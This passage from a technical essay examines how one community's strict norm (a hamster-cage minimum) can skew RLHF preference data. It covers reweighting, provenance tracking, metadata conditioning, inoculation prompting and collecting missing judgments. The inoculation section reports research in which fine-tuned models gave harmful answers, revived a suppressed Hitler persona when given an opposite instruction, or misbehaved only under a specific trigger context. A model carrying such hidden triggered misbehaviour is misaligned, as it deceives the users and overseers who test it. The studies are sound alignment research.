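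Developers can cap large weights to limit this loss. Capping the owners' weight at 3 raises the effective sample size to about 176, but the strict answer then wins exactly half the weighted pairs, because the cap changes the target to 25% enthusiasts and 75% ordinary owners.

Weights also can't supply missing views. If only one of the 1,000 pairs came from an ordinary owner, that pair's weight would be 900 and the effective sample size would be about 1.2. If none did, the formula would divide by zero, and the developer would have to collect new judgments. Weights don't help either if both answers in every pair are strict.

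### Trials of reweighting

Eckman and colleagues tested post-stratification on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They simulated two equally common types of annotator, one more easily offended than the other, and then deleted half of the labels from the more easily offended type. To restore the balance, they duplicated that type's remaining labels. Models trained on the skewed labels were worse at predicting what share of people would call a tweet offensive, and duplicating the labels reversed nearly all of that decline.

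The models' F1 scores, which depend only on the final yes-or-no decision, hardly differed between the skewed and the repaired data. A developer who checks only which answer a reward model prefers could therefore miss both a skew and its repair. Duplication also did not improve results for hate speech, a much rarer label, except on the tweets that people disagreed about most. The simulation guaranteed that the remaining annotators were typical of their type. In a real dataset, the 100 ordinary owners might not be typical of ordinary owners, and a weight of 9 would amplify whatever set them apart.

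In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) reweighted 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations about contentious subjects. They wanted the raters to resemble US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They calculated each rater's chance of joining a representative panel of 145 through sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They then trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the pairs, weighted by these chances, and another on the 5,737 pairs from a single panel.

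GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles drawn from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 US adults. The weighted model beat an unweighted one 52.0% of the time. The model trained on the panel alone, with a tenth of the data, beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

In theory the two approaches have the same target, because the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all possible panels. Something other than representativeness must explain the difference. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. They also trained its model on its few pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, although the ranking held when they shortened its training. Even the 52.0% may partly reflect another change, because the weighted run gave prolific and occasional raters equal weight and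 the unweighted run did not. That adjustment would be worth making for any forum where a few regulars write most of the replies.

Weights may also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights fades over repeated passes through the data if a network can fit all the labels. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, reproduced this in a simplified model, where weighting helped the network learn rare classes sooner but didn't change the solution it eventually reached. Weights also seem to affect larger models less than smaller ones, according to earlier findings cited in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

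These studies concern classifiers, and a reward model may not behave the same way. If the same two answers appear in many pairs with conflicting labels, no scores can satisfy all of them, and the weights determine the compromise, as in the worked example. If every pair has its own wording, a large model could memorise the forum's labels and the owners' labels separately. It is therefore safer to make few passes through the data and then test the model's strictness. Deleting surplus forum pairs avoids the problem, since a model can't memorise pairs it isn't trained on. This might partly explain why the single panel did so well.

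### Methods with other objectives

Post-stratification requires a target share for every group. Researchers have proposed several alternatives that don't require one, though some of them still involve a target. In this table, a group's loss measures how badly the model's scores fit that group's choices.

| Method | Objective | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Minimize the groups' average loss, weighted by target share | Each example's group, and the target shares |
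| Group-robust preference optimization | Minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss | Each example's group |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Maximize the reward of the group with the lowest reward | A record of which rater made each choice |
| Clone-robust alignment | Minimize the loss, counting near-duplicate answers less | A measure of how similar answers are |
| Population-proportional alignment | Give each answer a probability close to the share of raters who like it best | Comparisons among the same set of answers |

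*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shifts weight during training towards whichever group has been accumulating the most loss. In the worked example, a model with the same score gap for everyone would end at a gap of zero, because any move towards one group raises the other's loss. It would end there whether the forum supplied 900 pairs or 9, and whether its members chose the strict answer 80% or 99% of the time. The method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it does so equally well whether the minority has better knowledge or an escalated norm.

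Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. That could reduce contamination by tying the forum's standard to its name, but it doesn't determine what the model should tell someone who names no group. In simulations, their method gave the worst-served group better results than weighting by inverse group size, especially when the groups differed in both size and preferences. It also helped the worst-served of five countries when they tested a small Gemma model on survey questions. They acknowledge that it can lower average performance.

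*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) works without group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on a minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing, as the ratio of majority to minority raters went from 1:1 to 10:1. On the same two groups' preferences, the MaxMin model beat the starting model 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. A model trained with a single reward on the 10:1 mix did so 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority.

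GPT-4 simulated the raters in that experiment, using two clearly distinct sets of tastes. Real hobbyists would be harder to sort by taste, and Reddit votes can't be sorted at all because they are anonymous.

The method also has to compare one group's reward with another's, and Bradley–Terry scores provide no common scale for this. In the worked example, the strict answer scores 1.39 above the lenient one for the forum and 0.41 below it for ordinary owners. If the developer sets the lenient answer to zero for both groups, the owners are worse off than the forum whenever the model is strict, so the method favours leniency. Setting the strict answer to zero instead makes the method favour strictness, and both settings fit the data equally well. *MPO* (2025) relates MaxMin to the simpler approach of mixing the groups' rewards in fixed proportions. MaxMin in effect uses the least favourable proportions,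 so using it also means choosing a target population, but without anyone having to justify that choice.

Clone-robust alignment corrects for repeated answers, regardless of who voted for them. Standard reward training ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the data, so extra copies of one answer can change the ranking of the rest. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-duplicates share a weight. In their test, language models wrote descriptions of Paris and judged them. Adding near-copies changed the topic that the ordinary reward model scored highest from romance to art, but barely affected the weighted model. This should help when forum members paste the same reply under every beginner's question, but it doesn't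 correct for members upvoting that reply because everyone else did.

The remaining method addresses the exaggeration that happens after reward training. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer, a model trained the standard way, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, will give that answer every time. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of raters who like it best. Pairwise choices give only an upper limit on that share. Raters who like an answer best will choose it over every rival, so their share can't exceed u, the smallest share of raters who choose the answer over any one rival. The method gives each answer a probability equal to its u divided by the sum of u across all answers.

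Suppose that raters prefer a 100 cm minimum to an 80 cm one 44% of the time, 100 cm to 60 cm 70% of the time, and 80 cm to 60 cm 80% of the time. Each size's worst result against another is then 0.44 for 100 cm, 0.56 for 80 cm and 0.20 for 60 cm, which add up to 1.20. Dividing each result by 1.20 gives how often the model would recommend that size, which is about 37%, 47% and 17% of the time. Each size gets at least 1 / 1.20, or 83%, of the share it deserves.

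In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training chose films that beat a random pick 78% of the time but gave no weight to most people's favourites. The proportional method's choices beat a random pick 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least 49% of its proper share. Kim and colleagues found a smaller drop in win rate in a test with a 3-billion-parameter language model and simulated style preferences, where the proportional method scored 84.0% and DPO scored 84.8%.

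"Population" here means the raters in the data. The method would produce strict answers 76% of the time if it were applied to the 1,000 unweighted pairs, so the pairs would need post-stratification first. Even then, it would tell some owners that 85 cm is fine and others that it is cruel, in proportion to public opinion, which is odd. For most care questions, a single answer that describes the disagreement would be better, but the method can choose such an answer only if somebody has written one.

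### Whose judgments should count

In the worked example, the strict answer wins if enthusiasts make up more than 25% of the target population and loses if they make up less. Official statistics can tell a developer how many people are over 65, but probably not how many hamster owners are enthusiasts. And before looking for that number, the developer has to decide whether owners are the right population at all. With invented figures, the answer might vary like this:

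| Target population | Prefer the strict answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 55% | +0.20 |
| Hamster owners | 44% | −0.24 |
| Independent vets | 65% | +0.62 |
| Hamsters | Can't be asked | Unknown |

Weighting the data to match the public makes obvious sense when a chatbot serves everyone, and Sana and colleagues chose US adults for this kind of reason. But most people have never kept a hamster, and they may approve of a huge cage because it sounds kind and they won't have to make room for it at home.

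Owners know what it takes to follow the advice, and they are the ones who will receive it. But their idea of a normal cage may come from the pet shop, and "owner" covers both a child with a first hamster and someone with a dedicated hamster room. The group also excludes people who decided against getting a hamster because of these demands.

Vets know more about the animals, but they have no special authority over how much money or floor space a family should devote to a hamster. Their figures also may not be independent of the hobbyists'.

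Hamsters have the most at stake in the standards for their care but can't help set them. Enthusiasts tend to speak for them, which is part of how the enthusiasts' standards gain moral force. Experiments such as Fischer's are probably the closest anyone can get to asking hamsters what they prefer. In type 1 diabetes, the affected person may be a child who is old enough to have an opinion about eating birthday cake but too young to weigh the long-term risks.

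Developers can't use a formula to choose between these populations, because the choice depends on whose interests and knowledge should matter for the question. It seems reasonable to calculate the result for more than one. The choice hardly matters if the gap has the same sign for owners, vets and the public. If the sign changes, the developer has found a real disagreement that training the model to take one side would hide.

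A sample that matches a population's demographics may not match its opinions. Only 56 of the 145 people on Sana and colleagues' panel of "US adults" were in the United States. The researchers chose the rest to fit quotas for age, religion and other traits, and acknowledge that such quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A hamster dataset could match all owners on age, sex and education and still come almost entirely from enthusiasts. The developer needs to weight by whatever predicts strictness, which is more likely to be forum membership than age.

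Even with a perfect sample, pairwise choices don't reliably show how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average reward from such choices, even with unlimited data and only two people. Someone who scores the strict answer 5 points above the alternative picks it 99.3% of the time, and someone who scores it 50 points above picks it practically always. Their choices are almost the same, but the second person shifts the average far more. Weighted votes can therefore be used to count how many owners mind a strict standard, but not to measure how badly it would affect them.

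### Weighting by claim

The strongest objection to reweighting a whole forum is that it reduces the influence of the members' knowledge along with that of their severity. Suppose the same 1,000 raters also compared deep and shallow bedding, and deep bedding won 90% of the forum's pairs and 45% of the ordinary owners'. Deep bedding would win 85.5% of the pairs without weighting, but only 49.5% with the weights of 0.11 and 9. The weights that corrected the excessive floor size would also remove the preference for deep bedding, which an experiment supports.

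The developer can respond by choosing a different target for each claim. Pairs about bedding could keep their original weights or follow independent experts' judgment, while pairs about floor size would follow ordinary owners' judgment. In the diabetes case, clinicians should have the most influence on whether a low-carbohydrate diet requires less insulin, and families should have more influence on whether the diet is worth the trouble. Movva and colleagues did something related for individual users by adjusting only selected features, so a user could get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting only opinions they already agreed with.

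Weighting by claim is different from weighting by how much people agree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, to items where the wording of the question changes the answer, and to items whose labels vary a lot. The first two could remove a good deal of noise. But the third would reduce the weight of the pairs on which owners and enthusiasts disagree, while a norm that nobody on the forum dares to question would keep its full weight. The softer labels that Cho and colleagues derive from vote counts have a similar weakness.

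Someone still has to sort the pairs and decide which of the forum's claims are sound, which, as with relabelling, risks replacing the forum's standard with the auditor's. Many answers also make several claims at once. A reply that recommends 100 cm of floor and 40 cm of bedding gets one label, so any weight applies to both recommendations. Sorting also splits already scarce data into smaller groups. If the 100 pairs from ordinary owners cover ten claims, each claim has about ten pairs, and the standard error on a 40% share is about 15 percentage points.

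## Tracking where each judgment came from

A developer can give a forum's pairs less weight only if someone knows which pairs came from the forum. This requires provenance, a record of where, when and from whom each training example came. Most of the measurements and repairs described so far are impossible without provenance, but recording it won't make a model less strict unless the developer uses the record.

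### What to record

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Community | Weighting each group, and training matched models with and without a forum's data |
| Date of the post | Plotting the standard over time, and checking whether it rose before or after new evidence |
| Thread and original question | Comparing answers to similar questions, and limiting how many pairs one thread supplies |
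| Score, and when someone read it | Building pairs, and seeing whether a reply gained most of its votes after it reached the top |
| A code for each author | Separating changed minds from changed members, and limiting the influence of a few regulars |
| Forum rules at the time | Telling agreement apart from obedience to a rule |
| Later rewriting | Finding paraphrases, merged copies and machine-written versions |

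The rules matter because moderators can create an apparent consensus. If a forum deletes any reply that recommends less than 100 cm, the remaining replies will all agree, whatever the members think.

The time a score was recorded matters because a high score can attract more upvotes. Comparing a reply's scores from two dates would show whether most of its votes came after it was already ahead, but not whether its lead influenced those voters.

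*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers record each source, how they collected, filtered and deduplicated it, and which version they used in training. These records would help someone reconstruct a dataset, but measuring a forum's standard also requires the date and thread of each post.

Developers sometimes have these details but leave them out of the dataset. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from 187 subreddits, using each comment's time and votes to decide which one to mark as preferred. They describe each example as containing the subreddit's name, the question and the two answers. An auditor could reweight those examples by subreddit but couldn't use them to plot a trend over time.

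Even a complete public record wouldn't identify the voters. A subreddit's name shows where people cast their votes, but a popular thread can attract many people who never otherwise visit. A weight based on the name counts everyone who voted as a member.

### Where the record gets lost

Developers lose some information when they collect the posts. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus in which each Reddit post or comment is a separate document. A reply such as "way too small" is therefore separated from the description of the cage, and nobody can rate how strict it is.

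Deduplication removes more information about where a judgment came from. If 40 people post the same sentence about a 100 cm minimum between 2014 and 2024, a developer may keep only one copy. This usefully stops repetition from multiplying the sentence's influence, but it also hides how many people posted it and when they started. Keeping a list of the deleted copies would preserve that information without training on them.

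The next losses happen when people combine and republish datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by AI researchers and legal experts, examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 collections, including SHP. More than 70% of the licences on popular hosting sites were unspecified. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences analysed were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen. The researchers went back to the original sources and reduced the unspecified share to 30%, so much of the missing licence information was recoverable.

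The date of a comment about hamsters is probably less well preserved than a dataset's licence, which people have a legal reason to keep. The audit wouldn't supply the comment's date, because its time field gives the dataset's publication date, which shows only that the text is no newer than that. A 2012 comment in a 2023 dataset could appear eleven years newer than it is.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit by the same initiative, covered 3,916 datasets and measured the growth of synthetic text, meaning text written by AI models. The text datasets contained less than a thousandth as much synthetic text as web encyclopedia text in 2020, and a tenth as much by 2024.

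Synthetic text can express a norm without using any of the words that first expressed it. The multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote for Olmo 3 were based on Reddit comments, so they have an original source. But if a model has learned that 85 cm is cruel and writes new advice from memory, there may be no specific post to trace that advice to.

*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, separates how an item was made from how it later affected a model. For written advice, the record of how an item was made should include the model that generated it, the prompt and any source text. If several datasets came from the same strict model, an auditor could then avoid counting them as independent support for that model's standard.

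### What outsiders can find out

Public disclosure rules require much less detail than an auditor needs. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers report the main public datasets, any use of synthetic data and, for crawled websites, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A summary that names reddit.com would satisfy this part of the template without identifying any subreddit, date or vote. A small independent hamster forum might not appear at all.

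Reddit's business decisions also affect who can study its communities. In 2024 Reddit agreed to give Google and OpenAI access to its data. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, and later Perplexity and several data-scraping companies, for allegedly taking content without permission. Researchers outside these agreements often depend on older collections. Kumar and colleagues used one from April 2023, and the VASTU benchmark, discussed below, uses comments from 2016 and 2017 because those are openly available. The companies whose models outsiders want to audit may therefore have the best access to recent dates and scores.

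For a model with fully open training data, an auditor can search for the text behind an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each, choosing at random if there are more.
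4. It merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer.

The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because its makers sorted the text in advance. For most pretraining documents, users can also see the original web address, so an auditor could check whether an unusual phrase about hamster cages came from a forum or a charity's advice page.

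Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may have thousands of sources, and the 10 shown may not be the ones that influenced the model. The tool can also miss the real source if the model uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. For longer passages, it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source highly, because each new name broke up the match. Paraphrased advice would probably cause the same problem.

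Asking a chatbot for its source is even less reliable. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes tracing an output to its training data from searching afterwards for a source that supports it. A model could learn the 100 cm minimum from a forum and then cite PDSA, which does recommend 100 cm. The citation would be accurate but would not show where the model learned the standard.

### Telling a model which community it is

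A developer who knows the source of a judgment might hope that its name is enough for a model to work out the community's values. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested something close to this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. For each subreddit, they took equal numbers of comments from the top 5% by score and the bottom 70%, then asked models to tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

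| Model | Comment only | With the subreddit's name and description | With the parent comment too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Naming the community added only 0.01 to 0.03. The true effect may be a little larger, because the basic prompt may already have included the subreddit's description. The paper describes the prompt that way, but its results label the condition "comment only". Either way, prompted models did poorly. With simple prompts, they rejected more than 80% of the comments that the communities had valued, often because the comments were short jokes or contained swearing.

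Small encoders trained separately on each subreddit averaged 0.74, so the comments contained useful information that the prompted models hadn't used. But one encoder trained on all 15 subreddits together scored 0.73, so most of what it learned seems to be common to many communities, or at least learnable without a separate model for each. Even 0.74 is far from perfect, partly because a comment's score depends on things that aren't in its text, such as when people saw it.

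The prompted models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better. None of the subreddits concerns pets or parenting, and the test measures approval, not strictness. Still, the results are a good reason not to fill a gap in the record by asking a model what a forum "would have thought". They also fit van Nuenen's finding that models told to answer as r/relationship_advice commenters only partly imitated them.

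### Training with the source attached

A developer can instead use metadata conditioning, which attaches the source during training so that the model learns what kind of content tends to come from each source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then removed the domains for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

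A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten general tests after training on 160 billion tokens, the same as a conventionally trained model after 240 billion. When web domains were kept in the training data to the end and the model was then tested without them, its average fell to 50.3%. On one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when prompted with the web address of a trivia site and 53.6% when prompted with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

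In principle, the same method could tie a 100 cm minimum to the forum whose members demand it. The domain alone wouldn't distinguish one subreddit from another, but full web addresses would, and they worked about as well as domains in the general tests. The final phase could undo some of the benefit, because a forum's posts would appear there without their source. A developer worried about a particular forum could leave its posts out of that phase.

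Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, come closer to the question of whose standard applies. They trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country. Their main measure was how often a model shifted towards the right answer for both of two countries. At 3 billion parameters, a model that was given the country only in the question did so 21.4% of the time, compared with 24.1% for one that had also trained with the labels. The labelled model also gained 5.1 points on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries. But leaving a continent out of training made the model worse at predicting that continent's text, with or without labels.

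The ComPO experiment is the nearest test on online communities. Kumar and colleagues added the subreddit's name to each question and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO. They also trained reward models with and without the name. GPT-4 judged which answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit:

| Subject | Reward model accuracy, without and with the name | Model trained with the name beats one trained without it | Wrong name beats right name |
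|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1%, 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7%, 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 64.1%, 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4%, 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality (including some parenting) | 63.3%, 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The gains in accuracy are small, but that can happen even when the sources really disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the forum mostly chose the strict answer and ordinary owners mostly chose the lenient one. Without source labels, a model does best by always predicting the strict answer, which is right for 76% of pairs. Adding the labels lets it predict the lenient answer for owners, but this raises accuracy only to 78% because owners supplied so few pairs.

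The other two columns deserve some caution, because VASTU found that GPT-4o, a later model than the judge, predicted upvotes poorly. People who compared answers for eight of the subreddits also preferred the model trained with names, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. However, many of them weren't regular users of the subreddit they were judging.

Kumar and colleagues didn't report what their model said when nobody named a subreddit, which is the important test for contamination. They found that the name helped less when the question already made the subreddit easy to guess, so a question about hamster cages alone might make a model answer as a hamster forum would.

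Other results also suggest caution. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that training with labels can make a model worse at inferring the context from a short text. A beginner's one-line question is that kind of text. In Scott and Roberts's experiment, a reward model that saw subreddit names predicted votes better but made one of two chatbots more toxic.

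### Naming the norm to suppress it

Inoculation prompting uses a label to keep a behaviour out of a model's defaults. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the fine-tuning examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change how the model acts in general.

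In their most relevant experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French when tested without the instruction. A developer could likewise add "You tell owners that any cage under 100 cm is cruel" to the hamster forum's answers and leave the ordinary owners' answers unchanged.

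This might separate two pieces of advice in the same reply, which reweighting a whole forum can't do. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English, though it used capitals less than it would have without the instruction. A suitable instruction might similarly suppress the strict minimum while preserving the advice about deep bedding.

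Nobody appears to have tried inoculation on a community's norm. In the closest case in the paper, training GPT-4.1 on examples of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, made it give some harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the harmful answers, but the model kept the odd tastes. An instruction therefore has to describe the behaviour the developer wants to suppress. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that instructions work better if they produce the behaviour before training. Given VASTU's results, a forum's name alone would probably be a weak instruction.

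The suppressed behaviour can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against adopting Hitler's persona, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but many did when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A user who asks a model not to judge a cage by a strict forum's standards might accidentally bring those standards back.

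Diluting the data has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to their standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip. If all the hamster advice in a dataset comes from one strict forum, mixing in mild advice about other subjects could produce a model that looks lenient on general tests but is strict about hamsters.

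Newer versions haven't clearly solved this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method earlier in training, but related prompts still brought misbehaviour back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples with the unwanted trait. It gives the clean examples other prompts, including denials of the instruction, to make accidental triggers rarer. A developer who tries any version on a care norm should test it with plain questions, forum-like questions and requests to ignore the forum.

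### Privacy

The fields that help an auditor can also help identify a person. A username, a date and a few posts about a child's diabetes may be enough for a relative or neighbour to recognise a parent. Kumar and colleagues discarded usernames, but warn that even linking preferences to a subreddit could reveal sensitive information about its users' beliefs and behaviour. Methods for detecting which data trained a model carry a similar risk. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) acknowledges that its technique could expose private information as well as unauthorised training.

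A developer can reduce the risk by storing the month instead of the exact time and replacing usernames with random codes. Community names may not need to be readable during training either, since Gao and colleagues got the same average score when they replaced web domains with meaningless strings. These measures don't anonymise the post, because anyone who can see its text may be able to find the original with a search engine. The full record should therefore stay with a few auditors, who can publish totals for each community and year.

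Deleting the record altogether would create a different privacy problem. Reddit users often delete old posts, and a developer who has deleted the link between a post and its training example can't easily find the example and remove it. Removing it would protect the person only in future training runs, since a model already trained on the post may retain information from it.

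## Counter-sampling: collecting the missing judgments

Counter-sampling means collecting new judgments from people whom the existing data leaves out. Weights and source labels can't supply an opinion that nobody collected. If a dataset contains nothing from people who keep a hamster in a small flat and have never visited a forum, the developer has to ask some of them.

### Whom to ask

| Group | Where to find them | Likely bias |
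|---|---|---|
| Owners who never post | A general survey panel, with a question that picks out hamster owners | People who join panels have time for surveys and may rush them |
| Former forum members | Old accounts, or a panel question about past membership | Those with a grievance are the keenest to reply |
| Independent professionals | Professional registers, not the forum's own contacts | Vets mostly see sick animals, and may repeat a charity's figure |
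| Owners with little money or time | Pet shops, rehoming centres and short paid surveys on a phone | The busiest still won't answer |

The owners whose judgments are most likely to be missing are those who have never visited the hamster forum. Many others read it without posting. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) cites a rule of thumb that 90% of an online community's members contribute nothing, 9% contribute a little and 1% create the new content. Reasons for staying silent include having no need to post and wanting to learn the group's norms first. *Lurking in Social Networks* (2014) warns that a community may never hear from this majority. But silent readers have probably absorbed some of the forum's advice, and *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) notes that many of Reddit's silent readers probably vote, so the labels may already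 reflect their opinions.

Recruiting through hobby groups tends to attract enthusiasts. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* is a survey about a breathing disorder in French bulldogs, and most of its respondents came through Facebook. Women made up 90.9% of the respondents, compared with 56% of Danish dog owners in a representative study, and the researchers suspected that breed groups attract unusually invested owners.

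Animal charities have a similar problem. The *National Dog Survey*, which a dog welfare charity ran, covered about 3.5% of the dogs in the UK, but its researchers warn that people interested in welfare were more likely to respond, and that some may have given the answers they associated with good ownership. For another survey, *UK Dog Owners' Pre-Acquisition Information- and Advice-Seeking*, the charity Dogs Trust paid for Facebook adverts aimed at men and at people who weren't its supporters. That widens the sample, but respondents still know who is asking, so a hamster survey should come from someone without a known position on cages.

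*What Do We Know about Dog Owners?* comes closer to what a developer needs. It used data from the polling company YouGov, which drew a nationally representative sample of pet owners from a panel of over a million people in the UK, but only owners of dogs, cats or rabbits could take part. If one adult in 50 kept a hamster (an invented figure), finding 300 owners would mean screening 15,000 people.

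Former members are hard to identify, because an account that stops posting may belong to someone who still reads the forum. People who had a bad time may also be the most likely to delete their accounts, and the survey can't reach them once they do. Hamsters live for about two years, so many members leave only because their hamster has died. The survey should therefore ask former members why they left.

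Owners with little money are easy to miss, even in places that seem neutral. *Pet Owners and Antibiotics* recruited people through posters in veterinary waiting rooms, online and through personal contacts. A hamster survey that relied on waiting rooms would miss the many owners who never take their hamster to a vet. The researchers expected too many replies from educated, better-off older women, so they asked for each person's postcode and education. A survey about cages should also ask about housing and working hours, so that the developer can at least see who is missing.

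### Answers that differ in strictness

Even the right respondents can't reveal a preference about strictness if both answers are equally strict. Developers can easily create this problem by accident, because language models usually write the candidate answers, and a model that has absorbed a norm more completely will produce fewer pairs that differ on it. For example, if a model gives the strict answer 90% of the time, two independent answers from it will differ in strictness only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so collecting 370 useful labels would take about 2,060 pairs.

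In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to start conversations about anything they liked, about their values or about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider records how strongly someone feels, which a simple choice can't, although one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset by having people pick the best of four answers that a model had written to differ from one another.

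| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Demographically balanced samples | US and UK | All five countries |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28 to $90 |
| First set of answers | Independent answers from up to four of 21 models | Three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one |

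Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew small groups at random and let each group choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly, and groups made up only of men tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. Even the most popular model's answer had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite among those offered.

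Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of five countries. Respondents chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations. The answers differed in whether they reflected secular or traditional values, and in whether they emphasised self-expression or economic and physical security. People disagreed widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

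On average, four independent answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. When the researchers instead asked for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then generated new answers to PRISM's prompts in both ways and had GPT-4o pick the answer that better fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on the independent answers hardly changed, beating the original models about half the time. Those fine-tuned on the varied answers won around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, but not how well the method works with noisier human choices.

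Answers can vary in many ways without varying in strictness. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed more in topic, such as luxury or budget recommendations. A request for "diverse" hamster advice might therefore produce an expensive cage and a cheap one of the same size. A better request would specify four answers of similar length and tone: one that accepts the 85 cm cage, one that suggests upgrading when possible, one that calls it too small and one that explains the disagreement. Coders can place these on the strictness scale before the developer pays anyone to compare them.

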